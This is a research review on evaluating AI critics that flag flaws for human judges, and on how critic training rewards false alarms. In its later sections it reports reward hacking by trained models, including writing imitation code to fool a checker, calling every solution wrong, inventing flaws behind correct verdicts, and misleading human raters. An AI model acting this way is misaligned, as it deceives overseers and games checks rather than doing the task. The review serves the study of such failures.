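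This measures the effect of each kind of critique, but the overall effect also depends on how often the critic produces each kind. Suppose a valid objection makes judges 35 percentage points more likely to reject flawed work, and a false one makes them 30 points more likely to reject correct work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 97.4% of the buggy hardware modules and 11.4% of the correct ones. If 100 of 1,000 modules were buggy, its objections would produce about 34 more right verdicts and 31 more wrong ones. If only 50 were buggy, they would produce about 17 more right verdicts and 32 more wrong ones. The experiment would also have to measure how clean reviews affect judges.

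Each judge should give a verdict and a probability that the work is flawed, both before and after reading the critique. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) discusses an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. The probabilities people gave did not map consistently onto their yes-or-no predictions, so researchers need to collect both.

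Judges may be reluctant to change a verdict they have already given, so another group should see the critique from the start. Fogliato and colleagues compared people who predicted first with people who saw the AI's recommendation immediately, and found no clear difference in accuracy. A written argument could have a different effect than a recommendation.

The payment should reward judges for reporting honest probabilities. The fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) paid participants 35 cents for each correct verdict and entered them in a lottery for $20. Their chance of winning rose with the accuracy of their probabilities, and they could expect to earn most by stating what they believed. Wen and colleagues' payment scheme, by contrast, discouraged people from admitting uncertainty.

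Researchers then need to compare judges who have critiques with judges working alone, with the AI working alone, and with a rule of always adopting the critic's verdict. The AI's verdicts when working alone can differ greatly from its verdicts as a critic. GPT-4o rejected far more correct programs when Jin and Chen asked it to explain and fix the code than when they asked only for a verdict. If always adopting the critic's verdict is more accurate than having judges decide after reading its critiques, the judges are overturning more of its right verdicts than its wrong ones.

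A more accurate AI does not always help people more. *Beyond Accuracy: How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity improves AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) reports an experiment on perceptual judgments in which people sometimes did better with the less accurate of two AIs, when that AI's confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were right.

All these comparisons depend on a reliable answer key, and errors in the key matter more as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with their key, and found the key wrong or ambiguous in 12. Researchers should recheck such disagreements, along with a sample of cases where the AI and the key agree. Otherwise they will correct only the errors that count against the AI.

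### Discrimination and threshold

Signal detection theory separates a judge who has become more discerning from one who has only become more suspicious. Let *H* be the share of flawed work that the judge rejects and *F* the share of correct work that the judge rejects. The function *z* converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Discrimination, *d*′, and the threshold, *c*, are then:

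*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)) / 2

A higher *d*′ means better discrimination. A positive *c* means the judge is reluctant to reject work, and a negative *c* means the judge is inclined to reject it.

In the example of the judge who grades 200 answers, critiques raised *H* from 60% to 85% and *F* from 20% to 50%.

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| *z*(*H*) | 0.25 | 1.04 |
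| *z*(*F*) | −0.84 | 0.00 |
| Discrimination, *d*′ | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Threshold, *c* | 0.29 | −0.52 |

The judge became much more suspicious but no better at telling flawed answers from correct ones. With the critiques, the judge caught 85 of the 100 flawed answers. By the same formulas, a judge without critiques would catch 86 by lowering the threshold for rejecting answers until half of the correct ones failed.

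The formulas assume that a judge's suspicion is normally distributed, with the same spread for correct and flawed work. If it isn't, a change in threshold can look like a change in *d*′. Researchers can check for this by using the judges' probabilities to count how much work a judge would have rejected at a cut-off of 30%, 50% or 70%, and seeing whether *d*′ stays about the same.

If a judge rejects every flawed answer, *H* is 100%, and *z*(100%) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones, gives a standard correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of cases. A judge who rejected all 20 flawed answers would have a corrected *H* of 20.5/21, or 97.6%.

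Measuring *d*′ takes a lot of data. With only 100 flawed and 100 correct answers in each condition, the true change in *d*′ in the example could plausibly be anything from a fall of 0.6 to a rise of 0.5, although the drop in the threshold is clear. By a rough calculation, an experiment would need about 1,300 judgments per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in *d*′ from 1.1 to 1.4, which would raise an evenly balanced judge's accuracy from 71% to 76% when half the work is flawed. It would need more if each judge graded many pieces, because one person's judgments tend to resemble one another. A large number of judges also can't make up for a small number of pieces of work. Agarwal and colleagues therefore used statistics that allowed for similarities between judgments by the same person and between judgments of the same statement.

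### Realistic base rates

If only 10% of the answers were flawed, the critiques in the example would lower accuracy from 78% to 53.5%, provided that the judge kept rejecting the same shares of flawed and correct work. Real judges would probably adjust. The threshold that gives the most right verdicts depends on the base rate *b*:

best *c* = ln((1 − *b*) / *b*) / *d*′

When half the answers are flawed, the most accurate threshold is 0. When 10% are flawed and *d*′ is 1.10, it is 2.0, and the judge would reject only 7% of flawed answers and 0.5% of correct ones. This judge would be right 90.2% of the time, barely more than the 90% achieved by accepting every answer. If accepting a flawed answer did nine times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, the threshold that minimized harm would be 0. Researchers therefore need to state how harmful each kind of mistake is, as well as how common flaws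 are.

People usually move their threshold in the right direction but not far enough, a pattern psychologists call "sluggish beta". *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) describes it in laboratory tasks, quality control and the reading of dental images. It also appears when people use an automatic alarm. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains that a person can, in theory, do better by using one threshold when the system raises an alarm and another when it doesn't. In practice, people tend to set the two thresholds too close together. Researchers should therefore calculate *c* separately for work that the critic flagged and work that it passed.

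Judges adjust their thresholds by an unknown amount when flaws are rarer, so a team can't reliably work out their accuracy at a 5% base rate from an experiment in which half the work was flawed. But judges seldom see a flaw at 5%, so detecting the same improvement in *d*′ would take about 6,700 judgments per condition instead of 1,300. A reasonable compromise would be to measure the effects of critiques on an even mix of flawed and sound work, and to run a second group at the realistic rate to see how far their thresholds move.

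### The accuracy of confidence

The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the judge's stated probability that there was a flaw, and *o* is 1 if there was a flaw and 0 if there wasn't. A judge who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + *b*(1 − *b*)

Researchers calculate the first two by grouping judgments according to the probability the judge gave. Calibration error is the average squared gap between that probability and the share of the group that was flawed. Resolution is the average squared gap between the share flawed in each group and the base rate *b*, so it is high when the judge's probabilities separate flawed work from correct work. The last part depends only on the base rate.

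For example, a judge might grade 100 answers, half of them flawed. Without critiques, the judge gives 50 answers a 70% chance of being flawed, and 35 of them are. The judge gives the other 50 a 30% chance, and 15 of them are. With critiques, the judge splits the answers into the same two groups but says 95% instead of 70%, and 5% instead of 30%.

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
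| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Resolution | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.2725 |

Accuracy and resolution have not changed, but the judge is now so overconfident that always answering 50% would score better. An experiment that recorded only verdicts would show no effect.

This kind of overconfidence is common. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true, and 16% of those they called definitely true were false. A team that knows its judges' record can correct for this by reading "95%" as "70%". It can't correct poor resolution in the same way, because the judges' answers don't contain the information needed to sort the work.

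### Two reliance rates

If judges answer both before and after seeing advice, researchers can also measure how they respond to right and wrong advice. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) defines two rates for this. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the right answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their answer when it was right and the AI was wrong. Ideally, both would be 100%.

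The rates leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. If a judge rejects flawed work and the critic then objects to it too, researchers can't tell from the final verdict whether the judge relied on the critic. Without a record of the judge's first answer, they would count such agreement as good use of advice.

Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to classify 16 hotel reviews as genuine or fake. For each review, participants gave an answer, saw an AI's verdict and answered again. The researchers had picked the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half. One group saw only the verdict, and the other also saw the words that had influenced it most.

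| | Verdict only | Verdict and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |

People who saw only the AI's verdict kept a correct first answer 71.9% of the time when the AI was wrong, which Schemmer and colleagues take as a sign that they could recognize wrong advice. But these people also kept a wrong first answer 70.4% of the time when the AI was right, so they were almost equally stubborn in both situations.

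Adding the two rates and subtracting 100% gives a simple check. The result is zero when switching is unrelated to whether the advice is right. It was 1.5 points with the verdict alone and 8.3 with highlighted words, so the highlighting may have slightly helped people recognize good advice. It was about −4 for the dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study, who seldom changed their minds.

Reporting only one rate or one combined score can therefore mislead. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance but lowered relative self-reliance, so people followed more right advice and more wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised a combined score of "appropriate reliance" by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as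 often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong. A combined score can rise just because people follow more advice from an AI that is usually right.

Researchers can treat a critic's report of a serious flaw as advice to reject the work, and a clean review as advice to accept it. They should also ask which flaw persuaded the judge, because a false objection to flawed work can lead to the right verdict, and both reliance rates would count that as a success.

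### Relying too much or on the wrong cases

The usual definitions of over-reliance can lead to contradictory conclusions. Guo and colleagues note that people working with an AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should follow it more. Yet researchers who examine individual mistakes in such experiments often find that most came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people should follow it less. Both findings can be true if people accept some of the AI's wrong advice and reject some of its correct advice.

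Guo and colleagues separate the two problems by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information. In a hypothetical example, a judge and a critic disagree about whether each of 100 programs is correct, so exactly one of them is right each time. In 50 cases, the critic names an input that it says will make the program fail, and it is right in 45 of them. In the other 50, its objection is vague, and it is right in 15.

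| | Right verdicts out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Baseline: always follow the critic | 60 |
| Benchmark: follow it only when it names an input | 80 |
| Best possible result when following it 60 times | 76 |
| Actual judge | 64 |

The baseline is the accuracy of the better of two simple rules, always following the critic or never following it. The benchmark is the highest accuracy anyone could expect from choosing between the judge's verdict and the critic's in each case. The judge followed the critic 60 times, on 40 of the specific objections and 20 of the vague ones. Someone who also followed it 60 times, but chose the cases as well as possible, would follow all 50 specific objections and 10 vague ones, and would be right 76 times.

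The judge therefore falls 16 verdicts short of the benchmark. Following the critic too often accounts for 4 of them (80 − 76), and following it on the wrong cases accounts for the other 12 (76 − 64). Guo and colleagues call these the reliance loss and the discrimination loss. They divide each by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark, which is 20 verdicts here, to get 20% and 60%. Discrimination here means telling when the critic is more likely to be right than the judge, whereas *d*′ measures how well the judge tells flawed work from correct work.

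The two losses need different remedies. Telling this judge to trust the critic less could correct at most 4 verdicts, while teaching the judge to look for a failing input could correct far more.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. Explanations had not improved results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this hurt their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

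In a second experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from their judgments, so no explanation could have made people and AI together much better than the AI alone. Researchers can calculate the baseline and the benchmark from a small pilot before they spend money on testing critiques.

The benchmark may be hard to estimate when every case is different. For most of their results, Guo and colleagues calculated it as if the ideal decision-maker already knew how each case had turned out, which makes the benchmark too high. They reached the same conclusions when they grouped similar cases to avoid this problem. Even then, a real judge may be unable to use information that an ideal judge could.

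### Choosing what to show

Besides whether a critic helps, some teams want to know which cases to give to people and what to tell those people about the AI's opinion. Testing every possibility would take too many experiments. Agarwal (MIT) and colleagues found a way to predict the results of many designs from one experiment.

One method starts with an AI that gives a calibrated probability *x* that a statement is true. It then measures *V*(*x*), the share of statements that people classify correctly after seeing that probability. An AI deciding alone would be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The statement should go to a person if *V*(*x*) is higher than that, and the AI should decide if it is lower.

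We can also use the shape of *V* to decide how much to tell people. Participants were right on about 73% of statements when they saw a probability of 24%, and on about 79% when they saw 81%. With an equal mix of the two, they would be right on about 76%. If they saw only the average probability, about 52%, they would be right on only about 63%. When *V* curves upwards like this, people do best if they see the exact probability.

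Researchers can choose a design using *V* alone only if people's accuracy depends on the probability and not on how the AI expresses it. Economists call such a quantity a sufficient statistic. With one, researchers don't need to model why people respond as they do, such as how much effort they make or how biased they are.

To estimate *V*, Agarwal and colleagues had 1,501 people check 30 statements each, drawn from a database built on Wikipedia. Participants could search the web, and they saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, which it made without web access. They did better than GPT-4o when its estimate was between 33% and 69%, and worse when it was closer to 0% or 100%. The researchers used these results to predict how five designs would perform, then tested those designs on another 2,000 people.

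| | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides clear cases, people decide the rest with its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides clear cases, people decide the rest without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything with one of three probabilities (low, middle or high) | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything with the exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
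| People decide everything without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

GPT-4o alone would have been right on 73.3% of cases. When people had to decide every case, seeing its probabilities helped them, but they still did slightly worse than GPT-4o alone. The best designs let GPT-4o decide the clear cases and left the rest to people. Showing people its probabilities on those remaining cases added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. A critic might similarly add little on the cases it finds hardest, even if dividing the work helps.

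The predictions were close, but the method underestimated how well people did without AI by 1.6 points. Agarwal and colleagues think this is because the statements GPT-4o was certain about were also easier for people. The method treats someone who knows only the average probability as if every statement were that uncertain.

People were less accurate than they could have been, mainly because they trusted their own information too much. The researchers estimate that correcting this would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting how much weight people gave the AI's probability would have added only 0.1. Participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when GPT-4o was certain than when it gave a probability of 50%, but this seems to have reduced their accuracy only slightly.

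Since *V* describes people and not the AI, Agarwal and colleagues could also estimate what a better model would change. GPT-5.6 Sol with web search was right on 86.4% of a sample of the statements. If people made every decision after seeing the model's probability, accuracy would fall to an estimated 83.0%. The best division of work would still give people 13.9% of the statements, but it would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. These estimates assume that people would respond to a probability from the new model as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o.

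The method does not transfer directly to critiques because it assumes that wording has no effect, and a critique's wording may be what persuades the judge. If two critics are both 80% sure of a flaw, but one names a failing input and the other cites an obscure rule, judges would probably respond differently. A team could instead keep the format of the critiques the same, measure judges' accuracy at each level of the critic's confidence, and then check the resulting predictions in a second experiment, as Agarwal and colleagues did. Nobody appears to have tried this with critiques.

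### Repeated sessions

Judges who use a critic every day may come to trust it too much or start ignoring it. Most trials can't detect this. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithms that help people make decisions and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behavior over time.

They recommend measuring four effects, which these invented results from a fifth session illustrate.

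| Judges in the fifth session | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Have never had critiques | 70% |
| Have critiques for the first time | 76% |
| Have had critiques in every session | 68% |
| Had critiques in every earlier session but not this one | 65% |

The immediate effect compares judges who have critiques for the first time with judges who have never had them. Here it is a gain of 6 points, and a study with one session would have measured only this effect. The habituation effect compares judges who have always had critiques with judges who have just started getting them, and here it is a loss of 8 points. The two add up to the global effect, a loss of 2 points for judges who have always had critiques compared with judges who never have.

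The skilling effect is the difference in accuracy between judges who have just lost the critiques and judges who never had them. Here it is a loss of 5 points, which would suggest that judges had become worse at finding flaws for themselves. The study of Polish endoscopists raised the same worry, but it lacked a comparison group that had never used AI.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial to measure all four effects. Researchers randomly assign some judges to have critiques in every session and some to have none. Others start without critiques and gain them at different times, some from the second session, some from the third, and so on. The rest start with critiques and lose them at different times.

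Many trials instead decide at random, for each piece of work, whether the judge gets help. That is efficient, but every judge then sees a mixture, so nobody develops the habits of someone who always has help. Wang and Baiocchi calculate the resulting error for a simple model in which people agree with an AI more as they get used to it. Over a long trial, the estimated effect on accuracy differs from the true one by:

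error = −(1 − *p*)(2*a* − 1)*s*

Here *p* is the share of decisions made with help, *a* is the AI's accuracy, and *s* is how much full exposure raises the chance of agreeing with the AI. If people have help half the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and *s* is 20 percentage points, the trial understates the benefit by 8 points. If the AI is right only 40% of the time and *p* and *s* stay the same, deferring to it more makes people less accurate, and the trial makes the AI look 2 points better than it is.

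The double wedge avoids this error but needs more people because it spreads them across many groups. In simulations of the same model, it estimated the global effect more accurately only with more than about 175 decision-makers when *s* was 20 points, and more than about 3,700 when *s* was 5 points. A small team might do better to compare judges who always have critiques with judges who never do, which still measures the global effect.

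Practice can also change the results without any habituation. In Jain and colleagues' study, quotations stopped helping the more practiced fact-checkers, either because they had become more skilled or because earlier exposure to the AI had changed how they used its help. Comparing equally practiced workers with and without earlier exposure to the AI would separate these explanations.

Wang and Baiocchi designed their method for algorithms that recommend a single decision and don't change during the trial. A critic writes free text, and its developers may update it every few weeks. A team could use one version throughout the trial, but it would then have to judge how well the results apply to the next version.

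### What the human studies measured

None of the main human studies combines all these parts. The table lists what each study measured and an important gap in its evidence on how critiques affect verdicts.

| Study | Measured | Omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues, summaries | Criticisms, planted flaws found, ratings, choices between answers | False critiques of summaries known to be good |
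| McAleese and colleagues, code | Bugs caught and invented, choices between a correct and a faulty program | Verdicts on single programs known to be correct |
| Tufano and colleagues, code review | Issues reported, time, confidence | Programs without flaws |
| Agarwaal and colleagues, advertisements | Scenes marked as wrong with and without AI reports | An answer key for the main review |
| Dratsch and colleagues, mammograms | Accuracy with right and wrong suggestions | Radiologists working alone |
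| Si and colleagues, fact-checking | Accuracy alone and with right and wrong explanations | The AI's verdict without its reasons |
| Kim and colleagues, factual questions | Accuracy and confidence with and without reasons, for right and wrong answers | An unaided group in the main experiment |
| Jain and colleagues, fact-checking | Accuracy of people alone, AI alone and both together, before and after practice | Each person's verdict before seeing the help |
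| Tao and colleagues, research proposals | Acceptance of sound and flawed suggestions | Verdicts on someone else's work |
| Carro and colleagues, Rahman and colleagues, debate | Answers and confidence before and after the arguments | An adviser that is usually right |
| Recchia and colleagues, both sides' arguments | Answers before and after, confidence, AI alone | A planned comparison on questions the AI got wrong |
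| Agarwal and colleagues, fact-checking | Accuracy and effort at each AI probability, AI alone | Written reasons or objections |

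## Why does training a critic to find flaws reward false alarms?

A critic learns to raise false alarms when its training rewards real objections but penalizes false ones too lightly. Developers rarely intend this, but it can happen because raters miss false claims, because the training data contains little correct work, or because the reward depends on the critic's verdict or its effect on a judge instead of on whether the flaw it reports exists.

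### When an objection is worth making

Suppose a critic gains *b* points for reporting a real flaw, loses *k* points for reporting a false one, and gets nothing for staying silent. (Here *b* is a reward, not the base rate.) If an objection has a probability *p* of being right, making it earns an average of *pb* − (1 − *p*)*k* points. That is more than zero only if:

*p* > *k* / (*b* + *k*)

If the reward for a correct objection equals the penalty for a false one, the critic should object when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If there is no penalty for false objections, it should report every flaw it can think of.

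For example, a critic might assign probabilities of 90%, 60%, 30%, 10% and 5% to five separate possible flaws in a program. The table shows what the critic should do if a real flaw earns 1 point.

| Penalty for a false objection | Probability needed | Objections made | Real flaws reported, on average | False alarms, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 50% | 2 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
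| 0.25 | 20% | 3 | 1.80 | 1.20 |
| 0 | 0% | 5 | 1.95 | 3.05 |

Lowering the penalty from 1 to 0 adds 0.45 real flaws and 2.55 false alarms. In every row, the critic is equally good at recognizing flaws, and only its threshold for reporting them changes. Models don't have to calculate any of this, because reinforcement learning makes behavior that earned more reward more likely.

Comments from the code reviewer that OpenAI built for its engineers also have to be worth the time people spend on them. Trębacz and colleagues therefore subtract an amount *v* for the time it takes to check a comment, whether or not it is right. The critic should then object only when *p* > (*k* + *v*) / (*b* + *k*). If the reward *b* and the penalty *k* are both 1 and *v* is 0.4, the threshold rises from 50% to 70%. Some true comments are then not worth making at all, such as pointing out a typo in someone's private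 research notebook.

An experiment with unequal rewards produced an aggressive critic, as the formula predicts. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, trained a small critic whose feedback another model used to revise its answers to school math problems. In one version, the critic earned 1 point when a wrong answer became right, 0.2 when a right answer stayed right, and nothing when the revised answer was wrong. The critic lost only 0.2 points by spoiling a right answer. If an objection is as likely to spoil a right answer as to fix a wrong one, the critic gains by objecting whenever the answer is more than 17% likely to be wrong. The trained critic got more wrong answers corrected, but did not become much better at leaving right answers alone.

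Two other rewards, which counted making a right answer wrong as heavily as correcting a wrong one, made the critic too conservative. It protected right answers but got few wrong ones corrected. Under each of the three rewards, the critic got better at recognizing either right or wrong answers and worse at recognizing the other kind. A larger penalty for making right answers wrong can thus replace false alarms with missed flaws without improving the critic's judgment.

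### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT in four steps and added a search when it wrote its critiques:

1. Contractors took code written by ChatGPT and inserted subtle bugs. In one example, a function should return several separate lists, but the altered version returns the same list several times, so editing one changes them all. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in a review. OpenAI also asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
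2. Each contractor compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one based on the contractor's own description of the bug. They rated whether each critique reported the bug, missed anything serious, contained a nitpick or a fake problem, and was concise. They also gave it an overall rating.
3. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the overall ratings.
4. They used reinforcement learning to make the critic write critiques that the reward model scored highly.
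5. For each new answer, a search produced 28 candidate critiques by repeatedly making the critic quote part of the answer and comment on it. It then chose the candidate with the best total of the reward model's score and an adjustable bonus for each quoted passage.

### Long critiques and unnoticed mistakes

OpenAI told the contractors to favor critiques that were accurate, concise and free of nitpicks, so false claims counted against a critique. But longer critiques still tended to score better for coverage, even though they contained more false alarms. Contractors found these false alarms harder to check than the known bug.

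A penalty for false claims works only if raters notice them. Suppose raters give a point for every claim they believe and deduct a point for every claim they recognize as false. If they recognize a share *s* of the false claims, each false claim earns an average of 1 − 2*s* points, so inventing flaws raises the critic's score if raters catch fewer than half of them. Even if raters catch 75%, a false claim loses half a point on average, and the critic gains by reporting any flaw that is more than 33% likely to be real. If raters caught every false claim, that threshold would be 50%.

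After reinforcement learning alone, CriticGPT was more conservative than ChatGPT. It made fewer false claims but also missed more problems. The search then lengthened its critiques to an average of four comments at the standard setting. The instructions to contractors probably helped restrain the critic, but McAleese and colleagues did not train one without them for comparison.

### Too little correct work

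A critic can also learn to object because objecting was usually right in training. All the code that contractors had altered contained a serious bug, so a critique that found nothing wrong with it was always mistaken. McAleese and colleagues say that such code made up the large majority of their training data. The word counts in their appendix suggest a more even split, with roughly 7,300 altered answers and 5,700 unaltered ones, though some of the unaltered answers must have contained bugs of their own.

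The researchers had good reasons to insert bugs. Many ordinary answers contain no serious flaw, so they thought those answers were less useful for improving critiques. Contractors also agreed less with one another when comparing critiques of unaltered code, and critics trained only on those comparisons performed much worse.

A critic trained mostly on flawed work may overestimate the chance of a flaw when flaws become less common. Suppose three-quarters of the training examples are flawed, and the critic finds a feature that is twice as common in correct work as in flawed work. The odds of a flaw fall from 3 to 1 to 3 to 2, so the work is still 60% likely to be flawed, and a critic with equal rewards and penalties should reject it. If only 5% of the work were flawed, the same feature would leave a 2.6% chance of a flaw. A critic that still judged as it did in training would reject this work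 despite good evidence that it is correct.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) saw an extreme form of this in *Critique to Verify*. They rewarded a model for correctly judging whether math solutions were right, but about 75% of the solutions in the training data were wrong. The model quickly moved towards calling every solution wrong, which earns about 75% of the available reward without checking any of them. The problem disappeared when they used equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.

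### Right verdicts with invented reasons

Even with balanced data, a reward for the right verdict does not require the critic to find the real flaw. Shao and colleagues began by training a critic of mathematical proofs in this way. Experts had given each proof a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the critic's reward, provided it used the required format, was:

reward = 1 − |critic's score − expert's score|

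Suppose experts gave a proof 0.5 because it skips a minor case. A critic that also gives it 0.5 earns the full point, even if it reports an algebra mistake that does not exist. A critic that finds the missing case but treats it as fatal gives the proof 0 and earns only half a point. To address this weakness, Shao and colleagues added a check on the reported flaws themselves.

*Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) describes the same difficulty with second-order rollout, which means having a model critique an answer it has already sampled. Checking each step of a critique is hard, so critiques with faulty reasoning often get the same reward as sound ones if the verdict is right. Critiques are especially prone to this because a critic that guesses between "right" and "wrong" will often be correct, whereas few wrong calculations end in the right number.

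A critique can have the right verdict but a bad reason for it. Yang and colleagues gave a model the correct solution, had it write critiques, and kept only those with the right verdict. In small samples they checked by hand, 20% to 23% of these critiques were still inaccurate.

A wrong verdict lowers the critic's score, so this reward does not directly encourage it to reject correct work. But the reward also doesn't penalize the critic for inventing flaws in work that has other, real ones. A critic that has learned to invent plausible flaws this way can invent equally plausible ones in correct work that it misjudges.

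### Rewards for convincing the judge

Developers could instead reward a critic when the judge agrees with it or changes a verdict. A false objection that the judge believes would then earn as much reward as a true one. This would reward the critic for raising objections that are hard to disprove and for leaving out facts that count against them.

The best-known evidence that such incentives can mislead people comes from Wen and colleagues, who in 2024 trained models on three automatic substitutes for human approval. Two were reward models for questions about long passages, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. The third, for programming, rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, because people usually wrote a few simple tests.

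| Wrong outputs that people accepted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward based on verdicts on arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward based on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People tried at least as hard after the model was trained. On programming, they spent slightly more time and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model's programs were harder to read and often passed every test people wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actually being correct, the models' mistakes misled people far less often.

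Later work has cast serious doubt on the size of these effects. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code behind the experiments. They found that the reward models for the question-answering task were never given the passages, so these models could not check whether answers were correct. The model in training was given such short extracts that about 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from them, so it could not learn to answer correctly.

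The three researchers reran the general-preference version with full passages, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and higher reward no longer came with lower accuracy. They did not repeat the tests with people or rerun the other two versions, but they found that about a third of the programming task's prompts were also cut off. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real raters can't check everything either.

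The original figures are therefore poor estimates of what ordinary RLHF does, but the dispute helps show when training rewards persuasion. The reward model that had not seen the passage could score an argument only on how convincing it sounded. A rater who does not know Verilog is in much the same position when a critic cites an obscure rule. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

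Newer studies of persuasion mostly support that concern, though none of them involved training critics. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that rewarding a model only for changing beliefs substantially increased misaligned behavior, including fabrication, because the reward did not distinguish honest strategies from dishonest ones. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that changes that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. But *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), an experiment with people, found that training a model to imitate persuasive text made it better at changing attitudes, while further training on preferences added nothing.

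### When false alarms are the cheaper mistake

An over-sensitive critic can still be the better choice when its verdicts are used directly to train another model. Trębacz and colleagues say that automated checks used in training should prioritize catching mistakes, even if that means more false alarms.

Research on automatic checkers partly supports them. *Checking the Checkers* explains that when errors are random, the strength of the training signal depends on:

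*J* = 1 − share of wrong answers accepted − share of right answers rejected

GPT-4.1 accepted 1.8% of the buggy hardware modules in Mahmud's benchmark and rejected 58.8% of the correct ones, so its *J* was 0.39. A model trained on its verdicts would be rewarded for 41% of its correct modules and 2% of its buggy ones, and could learn from the difference. A checker with the two error rates swapped would have the same *J* but would probably train a worse model. In one coding experiment with a *J* of 0.3, the trained model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections, 14.6 when most were false acceptances, and 20.8 when there were no errors.

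The difference can be much larger when the checker's errors follow a pattern that the model can learn. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimals while deliberately corrupting the checker. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", one model learned to write imitation code with made-up output. *Checking the Checkers* reports that this model's final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker. When the checker instead rejected every correct answer written in English, nearly all correct answers failed at first, but the models found ways round the rule and still learned arithmetic, though later than usual.

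A false rejection withholds a reward for good work, but the model can still learn from good work that passes. A false acceptance can give it an easier way to earn the reward than doing the task.

### Where that argument fails

The case for an over-sensitive critic weakens when most of the work is correct. Suppose rejecting correct work does 1 unit of harm and accepting flawed work does 5.

| | Correct work rejected | Flawed work accepted | Harm per 1,000 pieces if 50% are flawed | Harm per 1,000 pieces if 5% are flawed |
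|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-sensitive critic | 30% | 2% | 200 | 290 |
| More restrained critic | 10% | 14% | 400 | 130 |

At these rates, the over-sensitive critic is better only if more than a quarter of the work is flawed. As a model improves during training, the flawed share of its work could fall below a quarter without the team noticing.

False rejections can also do lasting damage in training. If a checker rejects every answer on some topic, the model can learn nothing about it. *Checking the Checkers* describes a checker that rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems but 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter. Correct answers to the hardest problems are rare, and a model has the most to learn from them. In another study the paper covers, fixing a checker's false rejections raised the trained model's final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

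Even a method built around rejections needs them to be reliable. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies checkers whose rejections are more trustworthy than their acceptances. It instructs an AI checker of math solutions to name a specific error that changes the answer, and to accept the solution if a suspected problem is ambiguous.

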